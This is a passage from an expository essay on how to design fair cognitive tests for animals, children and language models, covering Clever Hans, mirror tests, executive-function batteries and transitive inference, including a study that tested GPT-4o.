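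Estimating a loading also requires individuals' scores to vary, so it is impossible if everyone passes or everyone fails, however large the sample.

A test can meet all these requirements, including strict invariance, and still involve different mental processes in the two groups. The factor ξ is whatever the items have in common within a group, and the equations do not specify what that is. For example, one group might remember lists of words by silently repeating them, and the other by picturing the objects. If longer lists were equally hard for both groups, and skill varied as much in one group as in the other, every loading and intercept could be the same. An experimenter could tell the two methods apart by making everyone say "the, the, the" aloud while memorising the list, because this would interfere badly with silent repetition and much less with mental pictures.

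## Redesigning tests for animals

Animal psychologists seldom have enough animals or shared items for these statistical methods, so they rely mostly on experiments, changing one feature of a task at a time to see whether the score changes.

The same apparatus can be a different test for different animals. Suppose a researcher always hides food under a red cup and never under a green one, and counts how many tries a marmoset needs to learn this. Most female marmosets can tell red from green, but most males cannot, so the males would look like slow learners even if they were good at learning. Parrish and Beran (2012), in *Thinking Animals*, support the call for "species-fair" tests, which suit the abilities and habits of each species. They warn that a poorly designed test can make a species look either more or less capable than it is.

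Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, give three preconditions for a valid comparison. Every animal must be able to perceive the apparatus and tell the stimuli apart, must be able to handle the apparatus easily, and must want the reward enough to take part and pay attention. Researchers can usually meet the first two. For marmosets, they use yellow and blue objects, or black and white ones, and design an apparatus that an animal with claws can handle.

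Motivation is harder to check. In one memory study, marmosets did a very easy version of the task before and after the main sessions. They beat chance both times but did worse the second time, probably because they had lost interest, since they had already shown they could do it.

### Clever Hans

The most famous animal whose abilities were overestimated by a test is a horse called Hans. In Berlin in 1904, he seemed to answer sums, read words and name musical notes by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to do all this, and many observers agreed. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that showed Hans could not do these things.

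In Pfungst's first comparison, Hans got 90 to 100% of questions right when the questioner knew the answers and at most 10% when the questioner did not. He was evidently getting the answers from the people around him, so Pfungst fitted him with blinders to find out whether he needed to see them. Hans strained so hard to look at the questioner that Pfungst had to set aside some tests as unclear.

| Could Hans see the questioner? | Large blinders | Small blinders |
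|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89% correct (56 tests) | 82% correct (44 tests) |
| Unclear | 18% correct (11 tests) | 72% correct (39 tests) |
| No | 6% correct (35 tests) | 24% correct (25 tests) |

The small blinders show how easily a control can fail. Von Osten counted the unclear tests as ones in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans got about half the answers right with the small blinders on, which would suggest that he did not need to see anyone.

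Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. Two observers with stopwatches timed the head and the hoof separately. When Pfungst was the questioner, his head nearly always moved first. The timings for von Osten, who fidgeted and made the smallest movements, were much less clear. But Pfungst could make Hans tap any number by giving the signals on purpose, and make him fail by holding them back.

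Von Osten sincerely believed that Hans could hear questions people asked silently in their minds, and he had tested this by trying to block the sound. Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong when von Osten thought the sound was blocked, and all 28 right when he thought it was not. Pfungst found that Hans could answer even when nobody had asked the question, aloud or silently. Von Osten's expectations had presumably changed his movements and so produced the results he predicted.

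### Dogs and the moving container

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, pair Hans with a case of the opposite error. Psychologists use the *invisible displacement* task to test whether an animal, such as a dog, can keep track of an object it can't see. The tester puts a treat in a small container, moves the container to a hiding place, leaves the treat there out of the dog's sight, and then shows the dog the empty container. A dog that understands what must have happened should search the hiding place. Dogs often didn't, and early researchers concluded that dogs could not track hidden objects.

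Dogs turned out to be following the container. In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues found that using a container made dogs do worse even on visible displacement tasks, in which they can see where the object goes. Dogs' failures when the movement was hidden were therefore poor evidence about whether they can track unseen movements. Later studies with other tasks suggest that dogs understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

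Few adult humans would answer a sum by watching the questioner's neck, or forget a treat because the box that had held it was more interesting. A researcher who imagines how a person would solve the task can therefore easily miss how the animal is solving it, or why it fails.

### Bitterman's systematic variation

A fish may do worse than a rat on a learning test because it learns differently or because it is less hungry. Making the two equally hungry would settle this, but nobody knows how to do that, so Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, proposed varying their hunger instead.

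His example concerns what happens when rewards stop. Rats that found food at the end of a runway on only half of their runs usually keep running longer after the food stops than rats that found it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite in a similar experiment. They kept striking a target longer if they had received food every time. To see whether hunger explained this, the experimenters kept some fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. Both groups showed the same pattern, so hunger probably didn't explain why the fish differed from rats.

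One method is to compare how animals respond to a change in conditions, rather than how well they score. A fish may strike slowly because the target is hard to see, but poor visibility would not explain why steady rewards make the fish more persistent. A researcher can then vary the target, the food and the effort, and compare the responses in the same way.

The drawback is that this method takes many experiments. Five features with three settings each make 243 combinations, and Bitterman accepted that researchers would have to try a sample of them and might miss the combination that mattered. He thought that a species probably lacks an ability if it fails under a wide range of conditions and another species succeeds under an equally wide range. The other species' success also has to be reliable. Rats that get extra practice at telling two stimuli apart sometimes learn faster when the experimenter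 swaps which one earns food, but more often they don't. Two experiments in which fish failed to show this effect are therefore very weak evidence that fish differ from rats.

*In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) takes the same approach to dogs. Because researchers have rarely used one procedure across species, it gives most weight to abilities tested by several methods and treats every negative finding as provisional.

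### Macphail's challenge

The psychologist Euan Macphail doubted that such methods had shown any difference in intelligence between species. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he argued that differences in performance could always come from *contextual variables*, such as perception or motivation, which are much the same as auxiliary demands. The list of possible variables is endless, so no one can rule them all out. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), he concluded that psychologists should assume that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent until someone shows otherwise. He attributed human superiority to language.

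Bitterman's own work gave Macphail some support. In the 1960s, he reported that rats, but not goldfish, got better at switching their choice when the experimenter repeatedly reversed which one earned a reward. Bitterman later withdrew the claim about goldfish.

In a matching task, a pigeon sees a sample, such as a circle, and gets food for choosing a circle over a line. It could succeed by learning the rule "choose the same one", or by memorising the correct choice for each arrangement of shapes. To find out which it learned, researchers switch to new stimuli, such as colours, for which the memorised choices are useless. Monkeys did well on the new stimuli, but early studies found little good evidence that pigeons did.

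*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes two changes to the training that closed the gap between pigeons and monkeys. Pigeons that had to peck the sample ten or twenty times before the choices appeared could match new stimuli, while those that pecked it once or not at all could not. Another team found that even twenty pecks were not enough if the birds trained with only two stimuli. Two stimuli make four arrangements, which a pigeon can easily memorise, but three make twelve. With twenty pecks and three stimuli, pigeons did as well as monkeys. Both changes affected only the training, and the pigeons still had to match stimuli that were new to the task in the final test, so their higher scores are good evidence of a hidden competence.

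In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Roger Thomas objected that Macphail had set an unfair standard. Macphail would accept a difference between species only if experimenters consistently reported that a species failed a task. But experimenters have trouble publishing such failures because contextual variables might explain them.

There is also no obvious reason to start by assuming that species are equal in ability. *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a statistical null hypothesis gets its special status from the design of an experiment, and that a general claim about animal minds needs other support. Macphail was right that failing a test is weak evidence that an animal lacks an ability, but failure is not evidence that the animal has it.

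Colombo and Scarf take the middle position that non-human vertebrates share the same kinds of ability but differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions. Monkeys learned the matching rule after touching the sample once and training with two stimuli, while pigeons needed more touches and more stimuli. That seems to be a real difference, even if both can learn the rule.

### The mirror test

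The mirror test is a harder case, because researchers have changed the mark, the response and the sense involved. Gordon Gallup introduced it in *Chimpanzees: Self-Recognition* (1970). He gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but after a few days they began using it to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put an odourless red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until he brought back the mirror, and then they touched them often. Marked chimpanzees that had never used a mirror did not do this, and neither did monkeys.

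Gallup concluded from the mirror test that chimpanzees have a concept of self. But the test also requires an animal to see well, reach the mark and care about it. In 2011, Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that only two of 82 Kenyan children, aged eighteen months to six years, passed a version of it, although most North American children pass by the age of two. Presumably the Kenyan children knew who they were, and something else stopped them from touching the mark. Rearing also matters. Schubiger and colleagues cite studies in which chimpanzees and gorillas from richer environments did better with mirrors.

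#### The cleaner wrasse

The biologist Masanori Kohda and his colleagues in Osaka adapted the mirror test for cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off the skin of other fish. Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026) describes a wrasse that first attacked its reflection, then darted about and turned upside down in front of it, and finally approached more slowly. The researchers then anaesthetised the fish and put a brown mark under the skin of its throat. Quanta Magazine's *A Self-Aware Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018) describes a marked fish turning its underside towards the mirror, diving to scrape its throat on the sand, and going back to the mirror.

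A wrasse has no hands, so researchers adapted the mirror test by looking for scraping instead of touching. The brown mark looked like a parasite, which gave the fish a reason to remove it. In a 2022 follow-up study, all 14 fish with brown marks scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Blue and green marks had no such effect, so a researcher who had used only blue marks would have concluded that wrasse fail the test.

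The choice of mark also created a new problem. In National Geographic, Gallup objected that wrasse are preoccupied with parasites, so a fish might see what looks like a parasite on another fish and scrape itself in response, without recognising its own reflection. Redouan Bshary, a biologist who had not taken part in the original study but later worked with the team, replied that he had never before seen a cleaner wrasse scratch its throat or swim on its back.

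Kohda's team tested this objection with photographs. Discover's *Can Fish Recognize Themselves?* reports that wrasse tried to scrape their own throats after seeing a photograph of their own face with a mark on the throat, but not after seeing one of another fish with a similar mark. This is strong evidence that the scraping was not a general reaction to parasites. Because the photographs were still, the fish could not have recognised themselves by noticing that the image moved when they did, so they must have remembered what they looked like.

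Kohda's experiments do not fully support his conclusion that fish have an internal sense of self, and that nearly all social vertebrates probably do too. A wrasse could learn what its face looks like in a mirror, and that a mark on that face is a mark on its own body, without being able to think about itself in any richer way. A chimpanzee that touches a mark on its eyebrow could also have learned only this much. Gallup would need evidence beyond the mark test to credit chimpanzees with a fuller concept of self.

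Researchers do not agree on which species pass the mark test. Faunalytics' *New Evidence Suggests Cleaner Fishes Recognize Themselves In Mirrors* counts only chimpanzees and orangutans as undisputed, while Discover also includes bonobos. Animals that fail can still understand something about mirrors. According to ScienceAlert, these include pigs, rhesus monkeys, manta rays and some corvids (the crow family), which have used mirrors as tools or tested how reflections work.

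#### A mirror made of smells

Dogs fail the ordinary mirror test, but they rely far more on smell than people do. In 2017, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz published an "olfactory mirror" test. Dogs could sniff canisters containing their own urine, their own urine with another odour added, or the urine of other dogs. The added odour stood in for the mark that is put on an animal's body in the mirror test, and dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when it was present. To check whether they just liked the new smell, Horowitz also gave them the added odour by itself, and they spent less time on it than on the mixture.

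This suggests that dogs know their own smell well enough to notice a change. But the chimpanzee in Gallup's test uses the reflection to find something on its own body, while Horowitz's dogs did not have to connect the canister with their bodies. A person could notice that a familiar coat smelled of smoke without thinking of the coat as part of themselves. The new version deals with poor eyesight, but it leaves out the step that made Gallup's result interesting.

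### Attention, motivation and task format

Most animal tests have had much less scrutiny. Schubiger and colleagues found that psychologists regularly check the validity and reliability of human test batteries but have seldom done so for tests of other primates. The team also reviewed what had raised or lowered scores in common tasks, including some changes in format that look minor.

| Task | Animals | What raised scores |
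|---|---|---|
| Getting food out of a tube with a trap in it | Four species of great ape | Being able to rake the food in, instead of only pushing it |
| Choosing the larger amount | Olive baboons and long-tailed macaques | Choosing between sets of tokens |
| Choosing the larger amount | Brown capuchins | Choosing between sets of food |
| Using an experimenter's cue to find food | Chimpanzees | A competitive experimenter instead of a helpful one |
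| Remembering where food is | Marmosets and squirrel monkeys | More places to choose from |

The results for choosing amounts resemble those for marshmallows and gifts in the first section. Baboons would do better than capuchins in a comparison using tokens, but worse in one using food. In the memory task, adding hiding places probably helped because it made guessing less worthwhile. A monkey choosing between two cups gets food half the time without paying attention, but one choosing among nine has more reason to concentrate.

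Schubiger and colleagues concluded that emotion and motivation affect scores mainly through attention. Personality can matter, though not always in the same direction. Bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on tasks about the physical world, but shyer ruffed lemurs did better on social tasks. Bolder male baboons were more eager to take part but scored no higher. In another set of studies, leaving out the marmosets that needed extra testing time did not change the results.

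They consider such factors a minor source of error as long as researchers control for them. That may be right for a well-run study, but their review mostly records whether scores went up or down and does not show how large the remaining error is.

The error becomes more serious when researchers combine several tasks into a *test battery* to look for general intelligence. If the same animals do well on every task, one ability may be responsible, or those animals may be calmer around people than the others. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, warn that a combined score for "general cognitive performance" also depends on which tasks the researchers chose, how accurately each task measures its target, and how motivated the animals were.

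### Do several tasks measure one capacity?

In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same tasks measure the same capacities in both species. They studied 185 Scottish children, mostly aged three to five, and 55 chimpanzees living in sanctuaries in Kenya and Uganda. They designed nine tasks that needed no spoken instructions, three for each of the usual parts of executive function.

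In the inhibition tasks, the children and chimpanzees had to ignore a treat they could see but not reach, and search in an opaque container instead. In the working memory tasks, they had to remember where a reward was while doing a second search. The shifting tasks mostly required them to stop following one feature of the containers, such as the type of box, and attend to another.

Völter and colleagues first checked each task for a *behavioural signature*, a pattern of errors or limits that would be expected if the task measured the intended capacity but not under rival explanations. For example, if a task measures working memory, adding a second search should lower success. On one task, it lowered the children's success from 85% to 56% and the chimpanzees' from 60% to 38%. On another, it lowered the children's success from 94% to 77% but not the chimpanzees', which was 63% without the second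 search and 65% with it. That task may not have measured the same thing in both species.

They then used factor analysis to test whether the three tasks for each function shared a factor. In both species, a model in which they did fitted no better than one that treated each task separately. For the children, several models of the whole battery fitted better than the model with nine separate tasks, including one with a single common factor and one with three related factors, but the data were not enough to determine which was best. None of these models fitted better for the chimpanzees.

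An exploratory analysis, which looks for groupings without specifying them beforehand, found one weak factor in each species. The factor explained 16% of the variation among the 95 children who had completed every task and 19% among 48 chimpanzees. In the chimpanzees, the shifting tasks grouped with a working memory task, but the inhibition tasks did not.

This makes even configural invariance impossible to establish, because neither species has a clear structure to compare. It also makes judging a species by one task risky. Völter and colleagues did not set out to compare the species' scores, and they note that the children were still developing while most of the chimpanzees were adults. But their averages for the inhibition tasks illustrate that risk.

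| Inhibition task | Children correct | Chimpanzees correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two boxes | 74% | 16% |
| Searching cylinders | 65% | 47% |
| Searching a grid of doors | 54% | 47% |

Researchers would report a very large difference in self-control if they used only the boxes, and a small one if they used only the grid. The grid did give the chimpanzees a slight advantage, because seven of its thirteen doors had food behind them instead of six.

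The weak structure has several possible explanations. Executive functions may be skills that depend on the situation, with no separate general capacity behind each one. Or the tasks may have differed too much in other ways, such as how much learning they required. Völter and colleagues also suggest that studies of human adults find a clearer structure partly because their tasks are so alike, often requiring the same reading and number skills.

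The samples were too small to decide between these explanations. Researchers recommend around 250 participants for stable correlations, and the pandemic cut short the testing of children. The study shows that three sensible tests of "inhibition" can fail to measure a single capacity, but it gives no good reason to think that chimpanzees lack executive functions.

### Can different bodies share a capacity?

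Redesigning tests in these ways assumes that a capacity stays the same when the body changes, so a good enough test could isolate it. Barton and Barrett (2025) dispute this in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*. They think an animal's senses and movements are part of how it thinks, so a researcher who removes their influence also removes some of the cognition.

One of Barton and Barrett's examples is the A-not-B task. A baby finds a toy several times in place A, then watches someone hide it in place B, and often still reaches for A. Babies who fail can succeed if an experimenter puts weights on their arms or stands them up partway through. Barton and Barrett argue that these changes should not matter if the task measures an idea of the object stored in the brain. They also cite a study in which monkeys watched sleight of hand. Capuchins and squirrel monkeys, whose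 thumbs can partly oppose their fingers, usually fell for a trick that relies on a hidden thumb. Marmosets, whose thumbs can't oppose their fingers, usually did not.

An octopus differs from us even more. Most of its neurons are in its arms, which keep exploring in complex ways after amputation. Barton and Barrett see little point in asking how much executive control such an animal has.

The case for shared capacities rests partly on *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions, as birds and bats did with wings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible example in the memory of western scrub jays and cuttlefish. The jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and avoid going back for worms that will have spoiled. Cuttlefish appear to keep track of what they ate, where and when. The two lineages separated over 550 million years ago,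 but both animals have to find food in places where the supply keeps changing. The philosopher Paul Griffiths cautions that convergence is harder to establish than inheritance from a common ancestor, because researchers seldom know what problems or constraints an animal's ancestors faced.

Macphail argued more generally that all animals benefit from learning which events cause which, wherever they live, so very different species could share ways of learning. He also pointed out that if two species live differently, that does not prove they think differently, so researchers have to test whether they do.

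Barton and Barrett's examples do not fully support their conclusion. The weights may have interrupted a habit of reaching for A. The habit would then be an auxiliary demand, and the baby's knowledge of the toy would be intact. The monkeys' thumbs affected what they expected a hand to do, but that does not show that the monkeys remember or learn differently. The argument works better against broad labels such as "intelligence" or "executive control" than against the specific claim that two animals both remember what they ate, where and when. Jays and cuttlefish can share that ability even if they store the memories differently, but a researcher who claims that they also share a mechanism needs evidence for that too.

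## One test given to children, animals and language models: transitive inference

If Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol, then Alice is taller than Carol. *Transitive inference* is reasoning of this form, from the *premises* that A ranks above B and B ranks above C to the conclusion that A ranks above C. Psychologists first used tests of this inference to study logic in children. They have since adapted the tests for monkeys, pigeons, wasps, fish and language models, and most adaptations changed how the test-taker learns the premises.

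A child can easily pass a three-item test without making a transitive inference. Alice is taller in the only comparison that includes her, and Carol is shorter in hers, so the child can answer "Alice" without thinking about Betty. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that psychologists avoid this by using five items. The test-taker learns four premises: A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. A always wins and E always loses, but B, C and D each win against one neighbour and lose to the other. The test-taker has never seen the other six pairs, and B against D is the only one of them without A or E.

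### Teaching the premises without words

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that children could not reliably solve such problems until they were about seven. Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, suspected that younger children could make the inference but had forgotten the premises. They used five rods of different colours and hid their lengths. Each child learned from feedback which colour was longer in each of four pairs, and practised until she knew them all. When the tester asked whether B or D was longer, even four-year-olds generally chose B. The psychologist Steven Phillips notes that later studies with tighter controls against short cuts have found the age to be nearer five.

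The test with rods still relied on a spoken question. In *Ordering and Executive Functioning as a Window on the Evolution and Development*, McGonigle and Chalmers (2006) describe how they removed the question in 1977 to test squirrel monkeys. The monkeys chose between coloured tins that were heavy or light, which they could not tell by looking. Some monkeys were rewarded for choosing the heavier tin in each pair, and others for choosing the lighter one. Once they had learned all four pairs, presented in random order, they chose B over D. McGonigle and Chalmers later gave children up to age six the same wordless version and another with spoken instructions. The instructions made no difference, and the children's results matched the monkeys' on every main comparison.

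Von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues (1991), in *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons*, also removed the physical relation. Their pigeons saw two arbitrary white shapes at a time. Eight pecks at the correct one earned millet, and eight at the wrong one led to five seconds of darkness and another try at the same pair. Two of the six birds learned too slowly to continue. The other four trained for 125 sessions and then chose B over D 87.5% of the time.

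Elizabeth Tibbetts and her colleagues trained paper wasps on pairs of colours, giving them a mild electric shock when they chose the wrong one. The wasps learned the pairs and tended to choose B over D. According to *Paper wasps capable of behavior that resembles logical reasoning* (2019), a paper wasp has about a million neurons, roughly as many as a honeybee, and honeybees had failed an earlier test. Tibbetts had suspected that the wasps' more complex social life would help them. But bee experiments usually reward right choices with sugar instead of punishing wrong ones, so the difference in results could also come from the training.

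The amount of training matters too. In *Transitive inference in cleaner wrasses (Labroides dimidiatus)*, a Japanese team reported in 2020 that this small reef fish, known from the mirror test, could pass the five-item version. But when Bonin and Bshary tested 19 fish of the same species with less training, the fish did not pass (*In the absence of extensive initial training, cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus fail*, 2023).

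### How B can beat D without an order

It is tempting to conclude that a pigeon that chooses B has worked out the order of the shapes. Counting rewards would not be enough, because B and D each win against one neighbour and lose to the other. But von Fersen and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, *value transfer*. Each shape gets some value from its own rewards and also picks up a share of the value of the shape that beats it:

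V_i = R_i + aV_(i−1)

The items are numbered from A = 1 to E = 5. V_i is an item's total value, R_i is the value from its own rewards, and V_(i−1) is the total value of the item just above it. The share that transfers, a, lies between 0 and 0.5. Suppose a is 0.2, and R_i is 1 if choosing the item is always rewarded, 0.5 if it is rewarded half the time and 0 if it is never rewarded.

| Item | From its own rewards | From the item above | Total value |
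|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 1.000 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1.000 = 0.200 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.700 = 0.140 | 0.640 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.640 = 0.128 | 0.628 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 0.628 = 0.126 | 0.126 |

B acquires a higher value than D because B appeared alongside A, which is always rewarded. A pigeon that pecks the shape with the higher value will therefore pass the test. It needs only a value for each shape and doesn't have to know that the shapes form a series.

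A pigeon experiment by Thomas Zentall, which the philosopher Colin Allen describes in *Transitive inference in animals*, provides direct evidence that something like this happens. The pigeons learned only two separate pairs, A over B and C over D. Choosing A always earned food, choosing C earned it half the time, and choosing B or D never did. Nothing in this training ranked B above D, but the pigeons still tended to prefer B.

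Even so, value transfer may not explain the five-item result. Aitken (1999) argued in *Alternative accounts are preferable to value transfer theory* that other theories of learning by association fit such experiments better. *Transitive inference in pigeons* reported two experiments that controlled for value transfer and concluded that it was not the only basis for the birds' choices.

### Distance and position as behavioural signatures

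Choosing B over D fits several explanations, so the choice alone does not show which is correct. In 2022, the psychologist Alex Taylor and his colleagues, Allen among them, argued that this is a general weakness of tests that measure only success. They recommended testing for behavioural signatures, as Völter and colleagues did with children and chimpanzees. Two pigeons with the same score may have made mistakes on different pairs, and those mistakes can show how each was choosing.

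Suppose an animal remembers the premises separately and joins them to make a comparison. To compare B with D, it must combine B over C with C over D, and comparing B with E takes another step. The animal can make a mistake at each step, so items further apart should be harder to compare. If the animal instead imagines the items along a line, items further apart should be easier to compare, just as it is easier to see which of two people is taller when the difference is large.

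People, monkeys and pigeons that have learned a series through training all do better with items that are further apart, which psychologists call the *symbolic distance effect*. This is good evidence that they are not joining premises step by step. But it does not show that they imagine a line, because value transfer predicts the same effect. In the table above, B and D differ by 0.072, while B and C differ by only 0.060 and C and D by 0.012. *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance* (1995) found that another reward-based model, a standard model of conditioning, could reproduce transitive choices in all the conditions published by then.

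Value transfer makes an unusual prediction about the *serial position effect*, the tendency to do better on pairs near the ends of a series. D and E differ by 0.50 in the table, more than any other neighbours, so they should be the easiest trained pair. If the series gains a sixth item, F, that loses to E, then E wins half the time. Its value rises to 0.6256 and its difference from D shrinks to 0.0024, so D and E should become the hardest trained pair.

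Von Fersen and colleagues tested this by adding one item at each end of the series. The pigeons' best pair, D and E, did become their worst. A mental line would not predict this, because pairs near the ends of a longer line should still be the easiest, and D and E would be only one step further in. The team then made the series a loop by teaching the birds that the last item beat the first. Two pigeons managed to relearn the pairs but chose at random on new ones. A loop cannot fit on a mental line either, so this result does not favour value transfer over a mental line.

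### Separating rank from reward

In the usual procedure, higher-ranked items are also the ones most closely tied to reward. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, instead gave the smallest rewards for the pictures that were most often correct. The monkeys still had to choose the higher-ranked picture, and they learned to do so. Yirka (2019), in *Experiments suggest macaques are capable of making decisions based on inference*, describes two computer algorithms the team used for comparison. One always chose the item with the highest overall rate of reward, and the other mostly did so but sometimes tried the alternative. Both did well when reward and rank agreed, but this kind of reward-seeking leads to errors when the two conflict.

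An earlier experiment, reported by Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, supports the same conclusion. It began by showing only the last two items of a seven-item list, F and G, so that F was rewarded many times. The monkeys still learned the whole list. Over many sessions with new lists, they even learned to expect that an unfamiliar picture would rank above F. People new to the task favoured F only briefly.

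Reward still affects monkeys' choices. Allain-Thibeault, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Rule- and Reward-based Strategies on Inferences of Serial Order*, taught macaques two lists, one with larger rewards, and then had them choose between items from different lists. Reward size and the distance between the items' ranks both strongly influenced the monkeys' choices, so they seem to have used both reward and rank.

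Linking two lists gives an even clearer contrast. In 1996, Robert Treichler and Don Van Tilburg taught macaques two separate lists of five objects, then trained them on one new pair, in which the last object of the first list beat the first object of the second. Afterwards, the monkeys chose largely as if they had learned a single list of ten. By the figures in the table, the fourth object in the first list has a value of 0.628 and the second object in the second list has a value of 0.700, so value transfer favours the second list's object, while the combined order favours the first's. The linking pair included neither object, so a reward account could explain the monkeys' choice only if training on that pair changed the value of objects the monkeys were not looking at.

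In some models, an animal can have something close to a represented order without reasoning from one premise to the next. *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance*, for example, proposes that an animal keeps an estimate of every item's position and adjusts it even when the item is absent.

Brain damage can also impair an animal's ability to order the items while leaving it able to learn the pairs. Allen describes an experiment by Jeffery Dusek and Howard Eichenbaum on rats with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The rats could still learn which smell won in each pair, but they were worse than healthy rats at choosing B over D. Olga Lazareva's laboratory at Drake University found that similar damage in pigeons impaired only the birds that had not been relying on reward values. Two pigeons can evidently pass the same test in different ways, so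 it would be misleading to draw one conclusion about all pigeons.

There is a strong case that macaques represent the order of the items. The case is much weaker for insects, because they have mostly been given only the basic test. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* tested bees with smells and concluded that they chose by the strength of learned associations.

### Is choosing B really an inference?

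Even a monkey that uses a mental list may not be doing what Piaget's children did. A child who accepts that Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol has to accept that Alice is taller than Carol. For a pigeon that has earned food for choosing B over C and C over D, nothing follows logically about B and D. As Allen points out, the experimenter could go on to reward D over A without contradicting the earlier rewards. McGonigle and Chalmers warn that training with rewards can build up a scale of preference, which is different from understanding a relation such as "heavier than".

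Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans?*, adds that the human and animal tests differ in how quickly subjects have to learn the premises. Adults typically see a new set of premises on each trial and draw the conclusion at once, while animals practise one set many times. He proposes an animal version in which a red dot marks the higher-ranked picture in each pair. After practising with several sets, the animal would see a completely new one and have to choose correctly the first time.

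Animals may already do something like transitive inference among themselves. Allen cites an experiment in which hens watched a stranger fight a hen that dominated them. If the stranger won, the watching hens never attacked it, and gave way if it attacked them. If the stranger lost, they were much more likely to attack it. The hens needed to see only one fight, whereas the pigeons needed 125 sessions. Dominance matters to hens, but the order of the pigeons' shapes existed only in the experimenters' plan. However, the hens' problem involved only three items, and a hen might simply avoid any bird it has seen win.

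### GPT-4o takes the test

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used transitive inference to show what researchers who test language models could learn from animal psychology. They recommend five principles:

- Design control conditions as if trying to prove your own explanation wrong.
- Check that the result holds when the stimuli change.
- Study how the test-taker fails, as well as whether it does.
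- Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
- Meet the test-taker where it is, while noting its limitations.

The first is the lesson of Clever Hans. For the fourth, they suggest borrowing the word "functional" from animal research. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults know what their pups have yet to learn. In the same sense, von Fersen's pigeons showed functional transitive inference.

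Rane and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In the simplest versions, they gave it a few premises and asked about A and C, or B and D. In longer versions, they gave it six premises about seven items, written with either "bigger than" or the sign ">". The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of eight characters.

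The last version was modelled on the animal procedure. GPT-4o was given two unrelated words, chose one, and was told whether its choice was correct. The seven words formed six neighbouring pairs, and each pair came up ten times. The test then paired words from the middle of the series that GPT-4o had not seen together.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A few premises, then A against C or B against D | 1.00 |
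| Seven animals, true order of size | 0.97 |
| Seven random strings | 0.92 |
| Seven animals, reversed order of size | 0.78 |
| Pairs of words with feedback, one trial at a time | 0.40 |

Guessing would give about 0.50, so Rane and colleagues treated the last score as chance. They concluded that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences.

The first four rows do not support such a strong conclusion. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time about strings it could have had no prior information about. The reversed animals add an auxiliary demand, because the model has to ignore what it has learned about, say, mice and elephants. People find this hard as well. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave adults statements about which animals were heavier and asked them to answer from the statements alone. The adults made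 more mistakes when the statements did not match the animals' real order.

The trial-by-trial version probably doesn't test the same inference, although its result is more striking. It replaces "bigger than" with "correct", which removes the relation that made the conclusion follow. A model given text in which B was correct against C, and C against D, can reasonably favor neither B nor D.

GPT-4o also learns the pairs differently from a pigeon. Training gradually changes a pigeon's brain, and in von Fersen's theory this builds up the values. GPT-4o's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed during a conversation. It got the neighbouring pairs right after three to five trials, which it could have done by finding the same pair earlier in the text and repeating the correct answer. So although the procedure resembles the pigeon's, it may have tested GPT-4o's ability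 to look up earlier answers, which would explain why it quickly succeeded with the old pairs and failed with new ones.

The people in Jensen and colleagues' 2017 experiment also had only feedback to go on, and they learned an order from it. GPT-4o did not do this under similar conditions, so its low score does show a difference in what it does unprompted. The score is little evidence of whether it can draw the conclusion once it has the premises.

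### Models that learn an order in training

A closer match to the pigeon's experience is *fine-tuning*, in which further training changes a model's weights. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, worked out why a simple neural network trained on neighbouring pairs would choose B over D. For a pair it has not trained on, the network's output is

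f(j, k) = r_j − r_k

where r_j and r_k are numbers the network has come to assign to the two items. If the output is positive, it chooses j. Suppose training puts every item one point above the next, so that A to E have the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. B then beats D by two points, although nobody trained the network on that pair. Any learner that gives each item a single number and chooses the higher one will be transitive automatically, and will find distant pairs easier.

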